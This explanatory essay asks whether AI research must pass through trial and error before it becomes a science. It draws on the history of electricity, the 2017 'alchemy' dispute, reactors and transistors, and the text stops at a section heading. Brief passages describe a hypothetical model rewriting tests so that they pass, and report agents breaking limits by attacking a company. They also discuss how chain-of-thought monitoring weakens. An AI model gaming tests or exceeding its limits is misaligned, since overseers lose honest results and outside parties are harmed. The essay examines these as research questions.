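# Must AI go through a stage of trial and error before it can become a science?

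## The question and the terms it turns on

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) get most of their results by experiment. They choose a design, train it on a large body of data, look at what comes out and change the design. They have little theory to predict the result beforehand. Some of them hold that every science starts this way and that AI cannot skip the stage. Others think that theory can lead, and the disagreement became public in 2017 over the charge that machine learning had become a kind of alchemy. Others argue that a mistake with a powerful enough system could be impossible to undo, which would rule out the usual way a science matures. Some argue that trial and error can still lead to a mature science, but only if researchers keep their experiments small enough to recover from.

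A science of AI here means knowledge that lets people predict, from stated principles, how an AI system will turn out or act in conditions nobody has tried yet. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear before anyone builds it. Because of how AI systems are built, their builders mostly find out what a new one does by building it.

### How a neural network comes about

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a text coded as numbers, into an output by multiplying and adding, layer after layer. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. They start out random, and training sets them. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the wanted one and computes an error. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, that is, how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little.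 The program moves every weight a small step against its slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Then it repeats this with the next examples, many times over. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its makers then train it further, for instance on sample answers, people's ratings of its replies, or tasks whose results a program can check.

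According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training, and the system's behaviours emerge from billions of adjusted weights that no human can easily decipher. Nobody specifies how the finished system should behave in each case.

The makers of a neural network can run it without being able to predict what it will do. They have all the weights, and running the network takes only arithmetic, so they can find out what it does with a given input by trying it. To know what it will do with inputs nobody has tried, they would have to understand what the weights do together, and nothing labels what each weight does. Two networks can score the same on every test their makers thought of and still behave differently on other inputs.

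One response is to train networks that people can understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, describes transformers (the design behind most current language models) with far fewer active connections. A person can follow some of their inner workings. But making the weights sparser reduces their capability, and the researchers have not found a good way to keep such networks understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

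### Trying things and exploring

Theory-poor experimentation means trying things and keeping what works, with no theory that predicts the results. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers treated it as inferior to real science. In the standard view, which Karl Popper stated most bluntly, an experimenter's job is to answer questions that a theorist has already framed.

In the 1990s several scholars found that this picture did not fit what they saw in old laboratory notes. Beauchemin and Staley credit three of them, Friedrich Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent, with independently introducing the term "exploratory experimentation". Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, applied it to work that has its own guidelines but no specific theory behind it. Such work is typical of periods when researchers lack a theory, or even a set of concepts, for what they see. Elliott (2007),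 in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, identifies four features in Steinle's case studies. Experimenters vary the conditions systematically. They try to extract regularities from the variations, often of the form "if this, then that". They frequently have to revise their concepts or make new ones to state these regularities. They also look for an arrangement with only the conditions the effect needs, so that the regularity is easy to see.

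The French chemist Charles Dufay worked this way in the 1730s. People at the time counted a body as electric if it attracted light objects after being rubbed. Some had reported that electric bodies also repel things, and others denied it. Dufay varied whatever he could, including the material, the size of the bodies, how they had become electric, the distance between them, and what else stood nearby. He arrived at the rule, quoted in Whewell's nineteenth-century history of the sciences, that an electric body attracts any body that is not electric, and repels it once contact or nearness has made it electric too.

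Dufay then found a case that the rule did not fit. He had a scrap of gold leaf hovering above a rubbed glass tube, which repelled it. The leaf moved away from another piece of rubbed glass but towards rubbed copal, a resin, although leaf and copal were both electric. No rule about a single electricity could explain this, so Dufay proposed two kinds, "vitreous" for glass and similar materials and "resinous" for amber and similar materials. In the passage that Whewell reproduces, each kind repels itself and attracts the other. The earlier rule became a special case of this one. Dufay knew of theories about what electricity consisted of, but he left them aside.

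The two kinds of experimentation overlap but are not the same. A laboratory that tries twenty training recipes and keeps the one with the best score may learn nothing about why it works. Changing one ingredient at a time, to find out when a behaviour appears and disappears, is much closer to what Dufay did. Steinle (2016), in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, points to a broad and little-studied field between testing a theory and mindlessly fumbling with an apparatus. Anyone who cites the history of electricity to defend present AI practice therefore needs to argue that the practice resembles exploration and not only fumbling.

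Waters (2007), in *The Nature and Context of Exploratory Experimentation*, holds that theory typically informs exploratory experiments without driving them, and that they differ from theory-driven experiments along several dimensions, some of them continuous. Much of the later literature separates background theory, which covers a whole class of systems, from local theory, which covers the particular system being studied. For someone who studies one region of the brain, a theory of how neurons signal is background, and a model of that region's parts and their causal relations is local. Many philosophers concluded that exploratory researchers have background theory but no local theory. Colaço, in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, disagrees, arguing that researchers who stimulate brains with magnetic pulses often use a local theory to decide where to look, and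 that they are still exploring so long as they do not set out to test it.

Elliott's own example comes from toxicology, where researchers had long relied on the rule that harm grows with the mass of the dose. The rule can fail for very small manufactured particles, because a smaller mass may do as much damage or more if it is divided into many tinier particles with a larger total surface area. Researchers had the old rule to start from and correct, but they did not know which property mattered, so they measured nearly everything about the particles, including their shape, charge, surface chemistry and even how they had been stored.

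"Theory-poor" is thus a matter of degree. People who build neural networks use background theory, including calculus, statistics and detailed knowledge of computer hardware. But they have little local theory, meaning an account of what a particular network, trained on particular data, will do.

### Kuhn's pre-paradigm period

While Steinle describes a way of experimenting, the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn described a stage of a whole field, the pre-paradigm period. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn (1962) uses "paradigm" to mean an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Franklin's work on electricity, that a community accepts as the foundation for its further research. Before a field has a paradigm, its members do not agree on concepts, methods or standards. Each writer on light before Newton felt obliged to rebuild the subject from the ground up. In the first half of the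 eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters, and Kuhn lists Dufay among these experimenters.

Without a paradigm, every fact looks about as relevant as every other, so people collect whatever is easiest to find, and Kuhn calls the result a morass. The seventeenth-century compilations on heat put heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, next to the warmth of dung heaps, which long remained too complicated for theory. Important facts were also left out. Hardly any of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it. Observers thought the bounce was mechanical, but it was the electrical repulsion that Dufay later made central. Even his result was slow to spread. According to Whewell, Franklin and his friends in Philadelphia still believed in 1747 that they had discovered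 the two opposite electrical states themselves.

Researchers can have theories even in a pre-paradigm period. Kuhn's electricians had several, partly drawn from experiment, but none that they all shared. These theories influenced what they tried next. Some of them thought electricity was a fluid, so they tried to bottle it. This led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, which Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would have found. Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than anything else to win the field over to his theory, although the theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. The episode gives some support both to people who want experiment first and to people who want theory first.

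### Three readings of "necessary"

The claim that an experimental stage is necessary for AI can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

On the historical reading, fields have usually gone through such a stage, so AI should expect one too. Kuhn calls the pattern "historically typical" and lists the study of heat before Joseph Black, chemistry before Boyle and Boerhaave, and geology before Hutton. He makes exceptions for mathematics and astronomy, which had firm paradigms before recorded history, so we can't check how they began, and for fields like biochemistry, which arose when mature specialties divided and recombined. Someone who wants theory to lead in AI could cite biochemistry and argue that AI can borrow from statistics and physics in the same way. Even apart from these exceptions, a pattern that usually holds may not hold for AI, and Kuhn's list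 contains no field whose experiments threatened people outside the laboratory on a large scale.

On the strict reading, no theory can form without the experimental stage. The best argument for this comes from Steinle. Researchers need a reliable language to state a hypothesis before they can test it, and sometimes they have none. When Hans Christian Ørsted found in 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle, others could easily repeat the effect but could hardly describe it, because the vocabulary of attraction and repulsion did not fit. Reports took half a page to describe an arrangement of a battery, a wire and a needle. André-Marie Ampère in Paris, and a year later Michael Faraday in London, developed the right concepts through months of intense experimenting. If AI is in that state, nobody can yet write down the theory that is supposed to guide experiments.

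Steinle's claim is too weak to establish the strict reading, however, because he writes that new concepts often, not always, go together with intense experimentation. Ampère and Faraday also began from the same discovery and arrived at incompatible frameworks. This counts somewhat against the strict reading, since it suggests that a good part of each theory came from somewhere other than the experiments. And because the strict reading is a claim about all possible theories, one counterexample would refute it.

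On the practical reading, a theory of AI could be developed without trial and error, but not in the time available. Whether that is true depends on how fast AI systems gain capability, how fast theorists make progress without experiments on those systems, and whether anyone can slow AI development until theory catches up. The history of eighteenth-century electricity offers little evidence on any of these. This kind of necessity is also unusual, because people could remove it by deciding to go slower, if they were able to carry out the decision.

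### Which systems, and what to predict about them

The claim that AI needs a stage of trial and error can be weak or strong, depending on how capable the systems in the experiments must be. The weak claim is that researchers must experiment with some working AI systems before a science of AI can exist. Small networks that a student can train on a laptop might be enough. The strong claim is that researchers need experiments with ever more capable systems. The strong claim does not follow from the weak one, so an argument for the weak claim is not enough to establish the strong one.

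Most of the danger comes from the strong claim, because following it means that people build, at each step, a system more capable than any they have observed. If they continue far enough, they reach superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Along the way, they face what some researchers call the first critical try, the first time an AI system could do irreversible harm on a global scale if its design were wrong.

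The answer also depends on what the science would predict. It could predict performance, meaning how well a system will do at a task, such as the share of exam problems it will solve. Researchers already have limited formulas for this, called scaling laws, which they fit to past training runs and which relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. The science could also predict what a system will try to do, where "try" refers to the pattern in the actions a system selects across many situations and does not imply that it has a mind. This second kind of prediction is the concern of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, including in new situations.

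Both objects depend on generalisation, which is how a trained system behaves in situations that differ from its training. Suppose developers train a system to repair software and reward it whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests. Training might produce a system that fixes faults, or one that gets tests to pass by any means available. As long as the system cannot edit the tests, the developers may see no difference between the two. If they then let it edit the test files, the first kind of system repairs the program, while the second may rewrite the tests. A formula that predicted the system's score exactly could be right in both cases, so the developers could not use it to tell which kind of system they had.

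## The view that working machines must come before theory

### The dispute over alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said in a prize speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that the field had become alchemy. He and Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had won the conference's test-of-time award for an older paper. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, Rahimi credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but said they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and that scientists later had to dismantle two thousand years of their theories. He wanted the systems used in health care and public debate to rest on verifiable knowledge.

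Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that, in the history of technology, the artifact has almost always come before the theory. People had the lens and the telescope before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He compared blaming machine learning for its missing theory to blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who began the theory behind it.

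LeCun also cited his own field as a warning. If the error, plotted against the weights, forms a single bowl, mathematicians can prove that the small downhill steps of training lead to the lowest point. A neural network's error has a much more irregular shape, so nobody could offer such a proof. According to LeCun, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods with guarantees, even though the networks worked well in many situations. He compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light while knowing that the keys are elsewhere.

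Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a similar reason for leaving the subject. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2019) quotes him as saying that nobody could design an intelligent machine without first having a theory of how it should behave. Neural networks later succeeded at speech recognition, image recognition and translation, where systems designed from such theories had failed. So a demand for theory can delay a method that works. It is harder to tell how much it delayed neural networks, because the paper attributes their later success partly to faster processors and far more data, which they might have had to wait for anyway.

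The following week, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by "rigour" they mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematics, so LeCun had partly been answering a demand that Rahimi had not made. They objected that empirical work had come to mean beating benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare methods, or "trying things until they work". They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, designed to explain what people see. They did not ask anyone to invent less or to slow down. Both sides therefore accepted that people may build working machines before there is a theory to explain them, but they disagreed about how well the builders were experimenting.

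### Why theory would come second

LeCun explained his list of precedents by writing that theorists, left to themselves, study simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. If that is the whole reason, only a lack of motive prevents theorists from producing a theory first, and a university or a government could supply that motive. The explanation is also not a reason to build more capable systems today, since neural networks have had practical importance for years.

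Practical importance may not be enough to draw people to theory. Csaba Szepesvári, a computer scientist at DeepMind, complained in a 2018 news report excerpted in Deric's MindBlog (2018) that a paper was more likely to be published if its algorithm beat a benchmark than if it helped explain how the software worked. A field that rewards papers this way can keep building working machines for a long time without getting much closer to a theory.

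LeCun was not sure that a simple theory would ever come. When Rahimi replied that all he wanted was "simple experiments, simple theorems", LeCun agreed that these were good for teaching, Synced reported, but said there might be no simple theorems specific to neural networks. He compared the difficulty to the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another, for which physicists have no general formula. This doubt fits poorly with his historical precedents. The steam engine reassures builders because thermodynamics later explained it, but a list of inventions that were later explained leaves out any that never were.

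By 2019 he sounded more hopeful. In a lecture abstract printed in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), he wrote that the field's goal should be to find an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence. He called empiricism a legitimate but inefficient method, and expected even a purely conceptual theory to speed up progress greatly.

*The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a 2021 Quanta Magazine essay by the physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, takes LeCun's side and goes further. Dijkgraaf argues that practical work can lead to theory. Shipbuilders, for example, improved their hulls by experience for millennia before physicists wrote down the equations of fluid flow in the nineteenth century. People usually picture abstract ideas leading to applications, as when Einstein's general relativity is used to keep satellite navigation accurate. Dijkgraaf thinks that alchemy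 itself may have been a necessary forerunner of chemistry, and he looks forward to a "golden age of modern-day alchemy" in AI and in fields like gene editing.

Dijkgraaf attributes to LeCun the view that AI is in a necessary adolescent phase, but LeCun himself said "almost always" in 2017, which is a claim about what usually happens. Dijkgraaf recalls that alchemy promised far more than it delivered, and says "we can only hope" that the present tinkering leads to deeper understanding. His example of the shipbuilders shows that practice can be useful without theory, but they had practised for thousands of years before the theory came.

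### The argument in steps

LeCun and Dijkgraaf argue mostly from examples. The reasoning that would make the examples more than a list goes roughly like this:

1. A theory needs phenomena to explain.
2. The most informative phenomena appear only in working systems.
3. Nobody can say beforehand which details of a system matter.
4. So people must build working systems before they can have a theory of them.

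A theory needs phenomena to explain. This requirement matters more for AI than for astronomy because astronomers could already observe the planets, while a neural network exists only once someone has trained it.

Still, some phenomena come from mathematics. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised in the 1950s. Newell and Simon thought a machine could solve any problem by searching through possible answers, as long as it could check each one. But the number of possible answers often grows very quickly with the size of the problem. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 20 cities he has about 60 million billion. LeCun says that complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, began when people realised this.

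If so, the theory came from a disappointing program, as the practice-first view expects. But anyone can count the salesman's routes with a pencil. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* also credits Jack Edmonds with defining one of the central notions of complexity theory. He was working on a mathematical problem about pairing up the points of a network. In this case, builders and mathematicians could find the same difficulty in different ways.

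### How large the working systems must be

There is good evidence that working systems bring surprises, some of it from LeCun's own career. For at least ten years he had tried to get networks to learn how the world works by predicting what comes next in a video. LeCun and Manyika record that when others trained networks to predict text, he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well. He had long advocated this general kind of learning, but had not expected it to succeed mainly with language. If a pioneer of the field could not foresee that, a theorist with no working system would probably have done no better.

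However, even a very small system can work and surprise people. In their speech, Rahimi and Recht used a network with only two layers, on which the standard training procedure failed to reach even a local minimum, a point where no small change reduces the error. A colleague objected that the case was extreme because its condition number, a measure of how unevenly a problem responds to changes in different directions, was 10²⁰. Rahimi and Recht lowered the number to 10⁵, saw similar behaviour and published the code for others to try. Recht wanted more work of this sort, and said in the 2018 news report, in a passage excerpted by Bownds (2018), that AI should borrow physicists' habit of shrinking a question to a "toy problem".

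This also answers LeCun's joke about the car keys. Windows on Theory grants that someone who only wants the keys should look where the keys are, but says that someone who wants to understand the terrain can sensibly begin where the light is good and work outwards. Researchers who follow this advice still experiment before they have a theory, so they accept the weak claim. They don't need the strong claim, about ever more capable systems, unless small systems lack the important phenomena.

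LeCun does not make the strong claim either, at least not for the kind of system most companies are building. In 2026 he said many people in AI think they already have the right basic approach and only need to scale it up. He disagrees, and expects advanced machine intelligence to require a few conceptual breakthroughs. He has a stake in this, since he chairs a company named after that goal. But his position shows that someone can want practice to come before theory without wanting ever larger versions of present systems.

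### Which details matter

The claim that nobody knows beforehand which details matter has the best support, and much of it comes from Rahimi's side. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Rahimi and Recht point to cases where changing only the order gave a very different training result. They withdrew another example, in which a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and the program then divided by zero. They accepted that this was an ordinary software bug.

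They also describe how a network's design and its training procedure come to depend on each other. Practitioners adjust the design until one of the usual procedures can fit it to the data. Switching to a procedure that reduces the error on the training examples faster can then make the network do worse on new examples. It took people who built many networks to notice this, because a theorist who studied the design or the procedure alone would miss it.

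Yet building alone does not show which details matter. To learn that, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time, as Dufay did with rubbed glass and resin. Rahimi asked for this kind of work, and Bownds lists two of his proposals. In an ablation study, researchers remove parts of an algorithm one by one to see what each contributes. In a sliced analysis, they break down the overall score by type of case to see whether a gain on some hides a loss on others.

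The usual practice was much looser. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post by a machine learning researcher, describes how a new idea typically comes to work. At first nothing works, then training runs but converges to the wrong solution, and then suddenly it works, often without anyone knowing which change did it. Researchers then report the best of many runs. If a team tries twenty worthless changes, and each independently has a one in twenty chance of looking like an improvement, the chance that at least one will is about 64%. Publishing such results spreads false beliefs about what matters along with true ones.

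In the same post, the blogger agrees with LeCun that people may use a method before they have a theory of it, but complains about how they treat theory afterwards. The blogger had found theoretical faults in two published methods, one for training networks that produce sequences and one for keeping a network from forgetting earlier tasks. Reviewers answered that the methods worked in practice, and someone added that one of them must be correct because it had won a competition. Here people were using the results of trial and error to dismiss an existing theoretical argument, rather than to make do without a theory.

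LeCun replied to such complaints in the 2018 report by saying "It's not alchemy, it's engineering", and that engineering is messy. He worried that too much effort on understanding would slow innovation. That matters if the aim is useful products, but it does not make the mess necessary for science. A laboratory that runs ablations and reports its failures is still experimenting without a theory, but these practices make it more likely to find one. Researchers also need such experiments to test theories. Hammoudeh and colleagues recount how other researchers tested predictions of the information bottleneck theory, a 2015 proposal about how deep networks learn, and found them wrong.

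### Pachocki's case from the largest systems

The best case for the strong claim comes from people who train the largest systems. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the study of deep learning "largely an experimental science" in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that the company works hard on principled algorithms and testable predictions, but that its large training runs are still experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He also says that they have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

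Pachocki argues that if no theory can predict how an AI system will generalise, its makers have to check by experiment. He considers their ability to check arguably more important at present than the alignment techniques themselves. His example of a failure is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents kept to a limit against manipulating people but broke other limits, although OpenAI had taught them in other settings the values behind the ones they broke. Nobody could have found this pattern in a two-layer network.

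He adds that progress on alignment has generally been linked to progress in capability. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring. Recent models write out reasoning before they answer. If developers base rewards only on the outcome, training does not directly push the model to keep bad plans out of this reasoning, so people can read it for warning signs. The method was not possible until such models existed. If future alignment methods also depend on features that only more capable systems have, theorists cannot work them out on small networks today.

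This is a serious argument, but his evidence partly reflects his position at OpenAI. A company that works at the frontier will naturally make its alignment discoveries there, but others might have been able to make them elsewhere. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that safety research needs its largest models. His admission that the company cannot predict how its systems generalise is more credible because it does not serve that interest.

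Pachocki also reports two things that count against the strong claim. He writes that experimental results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable, and that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. So a larger experiment may yield less understanding than a smaller one did, and a tool developed on one generation of models may fail on the next. Running more experiments does not automatically help either. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached their highest level in mid-August since the company began counting in January 2025. Three weeks later, the company's chief scientist still saw no theory of generalisation coming soon.

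His exception for help from more powerful AI changes the argument, because people would then build a more capable system both to observe it and to have it work on the theory. They would be relying on the system before they could predict how it would generalise. People can check a proof or test a prediction without trusting the system that produced it, so this is less circular than it sounds. But they would have to build and run the system before they had the theory, and they might need the theory to run it safely.

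Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants developers to scale only as far as confidence in safety allows, outside auditors or governments to enforce binding standards, and countries to coordinate to slow development when needed.

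## The view that theory can lead

LeCun lists the computer among the machines that came before their theories, but it may belong with those that came after. His list also leaves out the nuclear reactor and the transistor. People understood a good deal about all three machines before anyone had built a working one. A few examples cannot show what usually happens, but a single clear one would refute the claim that the working machine has to come first. Whether any of these three is clear enough depends on what people knew beforehand and what they still had to find out by experiment.

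### The Chicago pile

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*. If a neutron hits an atomic nucleus and frees two more neutrons, each of those can hit another nucleus, and the number doubles at every step. But Szilard knew of no element that behaves this way, and for years he looked at the wrong ones, including beryllium.

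The missing piece came from experiments much like those Steinle describes. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons to see what would happen, and noticed that neutrons slowed by paraffin often had a much stronger effect. Late in 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium, expecting to find elements close to it in weight, but in their chemical tests they kept finding barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split. In 1939, groups in Paris and New York found that each split releases more than one neutron on average.

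After that, physicists could calculate. According to EBSCO's *Fermi Creates the First Controlled Nuclear Fission Chain Reaction*, Fermi and his colleagues worked out that a reaction should sustain itself in pure uranium oxide with graphite between the blocks to slow the neutrons, as long as neither contained impurities that absorb neutrons. The quantity that mattered was the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before:

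neutrons after n generations = neutrons at the start × kⁿ

A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Physicists can measure k without a working reactor by putting a neutron source at one end of a small pile and recording how quickly the neutrons thin out with distance. Fermi's group began studying such piles in July 1941. A year later, according to ChemTeam's *The First Atomic File*, they had measured enough to choose a design.

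*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, reproduced by Atomic Archive, gives k as 1.07 for an arrangement with uranium metal, and 1.04 and 1.03 for two with oxide. These values are for an infinitely large pile. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, and a small one loses a larger share, so the group had to work out how big the pile must be for k to reach 1 despite these losses. They somewhat overestimated the size. The pile reached that point at three quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates, because the small piles had given values of k that were too low. Such an error could be dangerous, since people who trusted the calculation and built the full design might pass the critical size without knowing it.

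So while they built the pile, they left a piece of indium foil near its centre every night and measured the foil's radioactivity, A, the next morning. A grew with the number of neutrons passing through the foil. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by A. If k for an infinite pile were exactly 1, this ratio would stay constant as the pile grew. If k is above 1, A grows without limit as the pile nears critical size, so the ratio falls towards zero. They extended the line on their graph to zero to predict which layer of bricks would make the pile critical.

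According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Fermi was so sure of the outcome on 2 December 1942 that he stopped for lunch before the final withdrawal of the control rod. With every absorber out, the neutron multiplication factor, k, was about 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took more than 1,100 generations to double. A small percentage of neutrons also emerge late, which slows the reaction further. With a rod one centimetre past the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double.

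The pile was still an experiment. OSTI's *CP-1 Goes Critical* notes that basic questions about designing full-size reactors remained open, and that Fermi hoped to answer some of them with the pile. Even so, the government was already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont over Hanford, a $350 million plant based on what Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* calls the "then unproved Chicago pile".

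For AI, the case bears mainly on the strong claim. Nobody could have calculated the pile without the experiments on uranium, so it gives no reason to reject the weak claim. But Fermi's group did not need a series of ever more powerful reactors to understand the first one, because they could learn what they needed from piles too small to sustain a reaction. This worked because one measurable number determined whether a pile would sustain a reaction, and they knew how that number changed with size. AI researchers have no such number for predicting what a system will try to do.

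Scaling up still caused a problem that the physicists had not foreseen. In September 1944, the first large reactor at Hanford shut itself down within hours of reaching high power. Within days, the physicists used the theory to explain that xenon, a product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons. The Chicago pile had run at far too little power to reveal the problem. DuPont's engineers had left room for extra uranium as a precaution, and adding it overcame the effect.

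### The computer and the transistor

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to find out whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any statement of formal logic, whether it has a proof. To do this he had to define a mechanical procedure. He imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. He then described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other such machine when given that machine's table on its tape. This is the principle of the programmable computer, and Turing published it when "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations. He also proved that no machine of this kind can decide, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. It followed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether it has a proof.

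The first electronic computer to store its program in memory ran in Manchester in 1948. Its builders made it chiefly to test a new kind of memory, which held each digit as a spot of charge on the screen of a cathode-ray tube. Turing's paper did not explain how to build such a memory, so engineers had to find out by experiment how to store thousands of digits without losing any.

LeCun could reply that people did not need the paper to build computers. Konrad Zuse finished a program-controlled calculator in Berlin in 1941 without knowing about it, and much of computer science, including complexity theory, came after the machines. That weakens the case for theory as a guide to building. But it does not support LeCun's order of events, since a central theorem of computer science came before electronic computers and applies to all of them, including any built in the future. The theorem also limits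 what theory can do, because it rules out a general method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do. People can still prove things about particular programs, especially programs they wrote with the proof in mind.

Theory and tinkering alternated within a few years in the development of the transistor. By the early 1930s, physicists could use quantum theory to explain why metals conduct electricity well and semiconductors, such as silicon and germanium, conduct only a little. In 1945 William Shockley of Bell Labs used this theory to design an amplifier. He expected an electric field across a thin slice of semiconductor to attract charges and so control the current through it. When his colleagues tried it, the effect was far smaller than he had calculated. In 1946 John Bardeen suggested that this was because electrons trapped at the surface shield the inside from the field.

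Bardeen and Walter Brattain then tried various liquids, metals and surface treatments. In December 1947 Brattain accidentally washed off an oxide layer he had been counting on as insulation, and the device responded in a way they had not planned. Days later, they amplified a signal using two gold contacts pressed close together on germanium, though not by the mechanism Shockley had designed for. Within weeks Shockley had worked out a theory of a better transistor, with the working layers inside the crystal. Bell Labs first built one in 1950.

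The group knew from quantum theory roughly what to build and, after the failure, where to look for the fault. Anyone who cites the transistor in favour of theory in AI needs an equally good background theory, precise enough that a failed prediction indicates what went wrong. Calculus and statistics do not yet provide such a theory for neural networks.

### Castle Bravo

Designers with a good theory can also build a machine that works and still be badly wrong about how powerful it will be. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The fallout covered 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

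Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject as false the usual explanation that the designers left lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, out of their model. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) had repeated that explanation and asked whether the theoretical argument for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could be equally flawed. Lithium-7 was poorly understood at the time, and between March and July 1954 the estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold. But when Los Alamos ran the problem through its modern codes, it found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield, and the Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how the materials behave, and think the real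 reason may never be fully known.

The designers did better at estimating a limit than at making a best guess. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in *Castle Bravo* that the scientists running the test had also asked the designers for a maximum yield, and that 15 megatons did not exceed what the designers thought possible. The task force based its safety rules on that maximum. One of its leaders kept aircraft even further away, which may have saved lives. About 665 islanders still received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened at the planned yield too, because the cloud from a later 7-megaton test was not much smaller. Both men worked for institutions with a stake in how people remember the test, but if they are right, the greater mistake was the forecast that no fallout would reach the inhabited atolls.

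Bravo also gives the strong claim some support. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the device was still an experiment to get basic data for designing a weapon. Fermi's group could measure k on a harmless pile, but in 1954 the only way to make fusion fuel burn as it does in a bomb was to explode one. Theorists therefore had to run the dangerous experiment to check their calculations.

### Early theories of thinking

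Many of the first AI researchers expected theory to lead. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Newell and Simon treated their General Problem Solver as both a program and a theory of human thought. They asked people to think aloud while working on logic problems, then compared their steps with the program's. Work in this tradition produced search and planning methods that engineers still use, and detailed models of how people solve puzzles, but its theories never led to a machine that could see or hold a conversation.

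In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares accepts that those scientists failed, but regrets that most of the field then gave up trying to understand minds. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. He accepts what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the observation that methods that exploit more computation have kept beating methods built on human insight. But he thinks it concerns the fastest route to powerful systems. He considers the prospects of aligning an AI smarter than humans "quite dim" without a science of artificial minds.

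His demand for theory is fairly concrete. If it were met, researchers would write small programs by hand that do parts of what trained networks do, and that nobody knew how to write before. They would predict strange faults in a system before anyone had found them. Several teams with such a record would hold competing theories of what happens when a system grows, and a regulator could weigh those theories in deciding who may build a larger one. Even this would not satisfy him entirely. He points out that Newton's mechanics passed a thousand tests but would still give an engineer wrong predictions for a probe travelling at close to the speed of light.

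A reader who commented on Soares's post argued that Soares had the history backwards. The reader said AI could hardly have become less scientific just when researchers finally had machine intelligence to study, and that acceptance of the old theories had depended mostly on the status of whoever proposed them. That is too harsh on Newell and Simon, who tested their theory against people. But they had no machine that could do most of what people do, so they had no good way to find out how much their theory left out.

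### The mathematics of ideal agents

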